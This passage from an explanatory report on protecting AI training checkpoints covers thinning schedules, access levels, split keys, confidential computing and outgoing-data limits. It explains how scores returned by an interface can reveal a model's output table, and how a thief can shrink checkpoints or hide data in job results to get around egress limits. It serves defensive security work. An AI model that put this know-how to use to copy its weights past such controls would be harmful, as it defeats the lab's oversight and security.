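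Checkpoints that depend on each other complicate deletion further. *BitSnap* (2025) describes a system that saves one complete base checkpoint and then stores only the changes from it. The later checkpoints can't be read without the base, so the lab has to write a new complete checkpoint before deleting it. *Optimizing Frequent Checkpointing via Low-Cost Differential for Distributed Training Systems* (2025) presents LowDiff, which saves files of compressed gradients between complete checkpoints, so the deletion rules have to cover those files too.

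Outsiders can hardly verify that a company has deleted data or models. Clarifai certified to the FTC that it had deleted the photos, and told a member of Congress that it had deleted the models. It did not answer Reuters' questions about how many models there had been. A log can prove that a lab destroyed a particular key, but can't rule out other copies.

### Keeping fewer checkpoints as they age

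Suppose a trillion-weight model trains for 60 days and saves a 14 TB checkpoint every 30 minutes. Keeping all 2,880 checkpoints would take about 40,000 TB. A thinning schedule keeps many recent checkpoints and fewer old ones. This is one possible schedule, with the files that would exist on the last day:

| Age of checkpoint | What the lab keeps | Number | Total size |
|---|---|---|---|
| Up to 6 hours | All of them, complete | 12 | 168 TB |
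| The 14 days before that | One a day, complete | 14 | 196 TB |
| Older | One a week, weights only | 6 | 12 TB |

The lab would have 32 checkpoints instead of 2,880 and use less than 1% of the storage. It could still restart after a crash with little loss, roll back two weeks if it discovered a fault late, and study the whole run at weekly intervals. The lab could also double the spacing as checkpoints get older, keeping one or two from each doubling of age, which would leave 12 to 24 checkpoints from this run.

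Smaller projects often use simpler rules. *What Broke & Why* suggests keeping only the last two checkpoints, which is enough to recover from most crashes but not from a fault that began before both were saved. A checkpoint's age is also a poor guide to its quality. *From a Multilingual Streaming ASR Backbone to Kenyan-Language Systems* (2026) describes a speech-recognition project that chose the saved checkpoint with the lowest error rate instead of the newest. A program that thins out checkpoints therefore needs a list of exceptions, including the best-scoring checkpoints, those under a legal hold, and any that an audit will need.

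Very frequent saves should go first. The Beam run saved every two steps. If such a run uses Adam and stores its full state, a thief with two successive checkpoints can combine the gradient averages to get

$$m_t - \beta_1^2\, m_{t-2} = (1-\beta_1)\,(g_t + \beta_1\, g_{t-1})$$

which is a blend of just two gradients. This matters most for small fine-tuning jobs on confidential records. Once the run no longer needs these files for recovery, the lab should delete all but a few widely spaced ones, because any two saves that are only two steps apart allow this calculation.

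A lab can also store the weights apart from the rest of the optimizer state. The *Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* puts the size of a checkpoint at 12 bytes per weight, or 840 GB for a model with 70 billion weights. This figure excludes the 16-bit weights, since software can recreate them by rounding the 32-bit master copy.

Storing the master weights and the averages in two places with separate permissions lets a lab give people only the files they need. A researcher testing an old checkpoint doesn't need the averages, and an engineer studying the optimizer may not need the weights. When the run is over, the lab can also delete the averages and round the weights to 16 bits, which leaves 2 TB of the original 14. The training software has to write the master weights to their own file instead of the optimizer file.

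### Four levels of access

Most people who work with a checkpoint don't need its files. A lab can give them an interface that runs the model and returns results, and reserve direct access to the files for the few tasks that require it.

| Access | Suitable work | What can leak |
|---|---|---|
| Text only: prompts in, answers out | Most evaluations and product work | Enough answers to train an imitation |
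| Token scores and internal activity | Studying how the model works, testing for memorised text | Parts of the weights, confidential text |
| Submitted jobs: reviewed code runs beside the weights | Fine-tuning, comparing checkpoints | Weights hidden in the results |
| Files | Repairing training software, converting formats | Everything |

The access levels apply to old checkpoints as well as the current model, and a lab can set a different default level for each kind of checkpoint. Even text-only access can be risky if a checkpoint was saved before the model was trained to refuse dangerous requests.

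Interfaces that return more detail can reveal some of the weights. In the last step of a language model, an output table $W$ turns a vector $h$ into a score for every token in the vocabulary:

$$z = W h$$

In the largest K2-Horizon model, $h$ has 6,144 entries and the vocabulary has 250,624 tokens, so every list of scores lies in a space of at most 6,144 dimensions. An attacker who collects somewhat more than 6,144 different lists can calculate that space, which reveals the model's width and its output table, up to an unknown mixing of the table's columns. The table has about 1.5 billion weights, or 0.4% of the model. Labs can make this attack harder by returning only the few highest scores and limiting how many requests each person can make. Brundage, in *Why I'm Not a Security Doomer*, acknowledges that badly designed interfaces have let people steal parts of models, but considers this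 a solvable technical problem.

Submitted jobs are more flexible, but the lab has to check their output. A few charts or a table of scores should take up kilobytes, so if a job returns gigabytes, someone should look at the output before releasing it. A job can still hide data in the last digits of the numbers it returns, so the lab also has to review the code and limit how much data each researcher can take out each month.

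### Approval by two people

For the most sensitive operations, a lab can require two people to agree. It can enforce this with mathematics as well as with rules, by splitting the key to a checkpoint into two parts. The lab picks a random string of bits $a$, as long as the key $k$, and calculates

$$b = k \oplus a$$

where $\oplus$ compares the bits in each position and gives 1 if they differ and 0 if they match. For the key 1011 and the random string 0110, $b$ is 1101. Combining 0110 and 1101 in the same way gives 1011 again. One person holds $a$ and another holds $b$. Neither learns anything about the key from one part, because every possible key would be equally likely.

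A split key suits archived models because a lab seldom opens them. For a running job that saves every 30 minutes, one approval has to cover the whole job, and the lab can reserve two-person approval for unusual actions, such as raising a limit on outgoing data.

Destroying a key should also take two people. Otherwise one angry or careless employee could delete months of training or the evidence of an incident. If the lab has promised to preserve a model, it needs spare copies of both parts in case a holder leaves or a device fails.

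### Confidential computing

Confidential computing protects a checkpoint while software is using it, when ordinary encryption no longer does. RAND's *Confidential Computing, Secure Enclaves, and Attestation* lists versions from AMD, Intel, Arm and the large cloud companies.

Pattern Labs and Anthropic's *Confidential Inference Systems* (2025) explains how this works for running a finished model. Applied to a checkpoint, the main steps are:

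1. The processor starts a protected area, called a trusted execution environment, that even the operating system can't read.
2. The hardware measures the code in that area, in effect by hashing it, and signs the result. This signed statement is called an attestation.
3. A key server checks the signature and compares the measurement with a list of approved programs.
4. If they match, the server releases the checkpoint's key to the protected area, and the program decrypts the weights there.

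This arrangement also avoids the risk of losing a key stored on only one machine. After a hardware failure, a replacement machine can prove that it is running the approved program and get the key from the server. The program encrypts the next checkpoint before writing it, so the storage system never receives unencrypted weights.

The weights also have to be protected as they move between the CPU and the accelerators. Some accelerators, such as NVIDIA's H100, can decrypt the data themselves, while others have to share the CPU's protected area through an extra connection. Pattern Labs and Anthropic exclude training from the scope of their design, along with the links between accelerators that large training runs rely on at every step. They do suggest that the owner of a dangerous model may want to isolate its weights from the start of pretraining, so that even the owner can't access them directly.

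Insecure backups can defeat the whole system. If the approved program writes one unencrypted checkpoint for convenience, a thief can steal that copy without breaking into the protected area. The protection also turns off the debugging tools and performance counters that engineers use to find faults. They would have to reproduce the fault on a test machine with a less valuable model, which may be impossible if the fault appears only at full scale.

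In early 2025 Brundage reported that available versions of confidential computing could not yet handle production-size models and that nobody had tested them enough against serious attackers. Chips have improved since then, but a lab should still treat confidential computing as an addition to other controls.

### Limits on outgoing data

A limit on outgoing traffic slows down a thief who has got past the other defences. The time to send a file of $S$ bytes over a link that carries $B$ bits per second is

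$$t = \frac{8S}{B}$$

The table covers the 14 TB resumable checkpoint of a trillion-weight model, its 2 TB of 16-bit weights and two compressed versions. The 0.5 TB version uses 4 bits per weight. The last column assumes that the thief already has an earlier checkpoint and takes only the changes. In tests on GPT models, *BitSnap* compressed weights by a factor of 16 by storing only the changes, which would reduce 2 TB to 0.125 TB.

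| Outgoing limit | 14 TB | 2 TB | 0.5 TB | 0.125 TB |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 gigabits per second | 19 minutes | 2.7 minutes | 40 seconds | 10 seconds |
| 1 gigabit per second | 31 hours | 4.4 hours | 67 minutes | 17 minutes |
| 100 megabits per second | 13 days | 44 hours | 11 hours | 2.8 hours |
| 10 megabits per second | 130 days | 19 days | 4.6 days | 28 hours |
| 1 megabit per second | 3.5 years | 6 months | 46 days | 12 days |
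| 100 GB per year | 140 years | 20 years | 5 years | 15 months |

The 14 TB column matters least, because a thief can steal a checkpoint 28 times as fast by leaving out the optimizer's averages and rounding the weights. Optimizer values also compress less than weights do, shrinking by a factor of two in *BitSnap*'s tests. A thief who already has one checkpoint can steal the next even faster by taking only the changes. A lab that discovers such a theft should tighten its limits and not rely on the size of later checkpoints to protect them.

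The lowest workable limit depends on what else uses the link. A service that sends its users a million tokens per second, at about four bytes each, needs about 32 megabits per second. A thief who used all of that capacity could send 2 TB in less than six days. A training cluster that sends out only measurements needs far less. A thousand four-byte measurements every 22 seconds, the estimated length of one Kimi K2 step, come to about 180 bytes per second, and sending 2 TB at that rate would take around 350 years. This difference is a good reason to keep checkpoints away from the machines that serve customers. Training setups that send new weights to other sites can't use such a low limit.

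A limit on outgoing traffic protects the weights only if someone notices the leak in time. At 1 megabit per second, a lab that reviews its traffic once a week can lose 76 GB between reviews, which is 15% of the 4-bit model. The limit has to apply to the combined traffic on all outgoing links, and it can't stop someone from carrying a drive out of the building.

### What restrictions cost researchers

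Brundage, a former OpenAI policy researcher who supports strong protection for weights, also describes the arguments against it. If fewer employees can access the weights, fewer can contribute to the work. Compartmentalizing knowledge means fewer people look at each problem. No company is more than a few months ahead of its closest competitor, so a measure that halved the speed of research, or drove researchers to a rival, would be untenable.

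Restricting access may hinder safety research more than product work. A product team can usually work with prompts and answers, but someone studying how a model came to deceive its users may need its internal activity at many checkpoints. Such work is often exploratory, and each result suggests the next test. If each test takes ten minutes but approval takes a day, a researcher can run one test a day instead of dozens. Researchers outside the lab have even less access, although they may be the most willing to publish bad news about a model. Anthropic's preservation promise is of little use to them if they can't get access to the archive.

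Brundage's main reply is that almost all uses of AI, including those by researchers at these companies, don't require direct access to the weights. This is convincing for evaluations and most fine-tuning, where a good interface can even save time because researchers don't have to set up the model themselves. It is less convincing for debugging or for comparing raw weights between checkpoints. There seem to be no published measurements of how much restricting access slows a frontier lab, so both critics and defenders rely on experience and judgement.

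Brundage also proposes matching the controls to each model's sensitivity. A lab could leave small trial models fairly open and restrict only the checkpoints of its most capable ones. Companies could share the cost of developing secure interfaces, with government support, instead of each building its own. Brundage cites single sign-on, which lets people use many systems with one login, as a security measure that also made work easier.

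Approving common tools in advance would remove much of the delay. A lab can review a program that records a model's internal activity once, then let researchers run it on any checkpoint without further approval. Researchers can also develop new methods on open models first. The 7-billion-weight K2-Horizon model comes with 70 checkpoints of roughly 18 GB each, small enough for a researcher to download them all and try hundreds of ideas without anyone's permission. The lab would then need to review only the programs that work before they run on its own checkpoints. Some behaviours appear only in the largest models, so the lab would still need a few people with the time and permission to explore those models' checkpoints in an isolated room.
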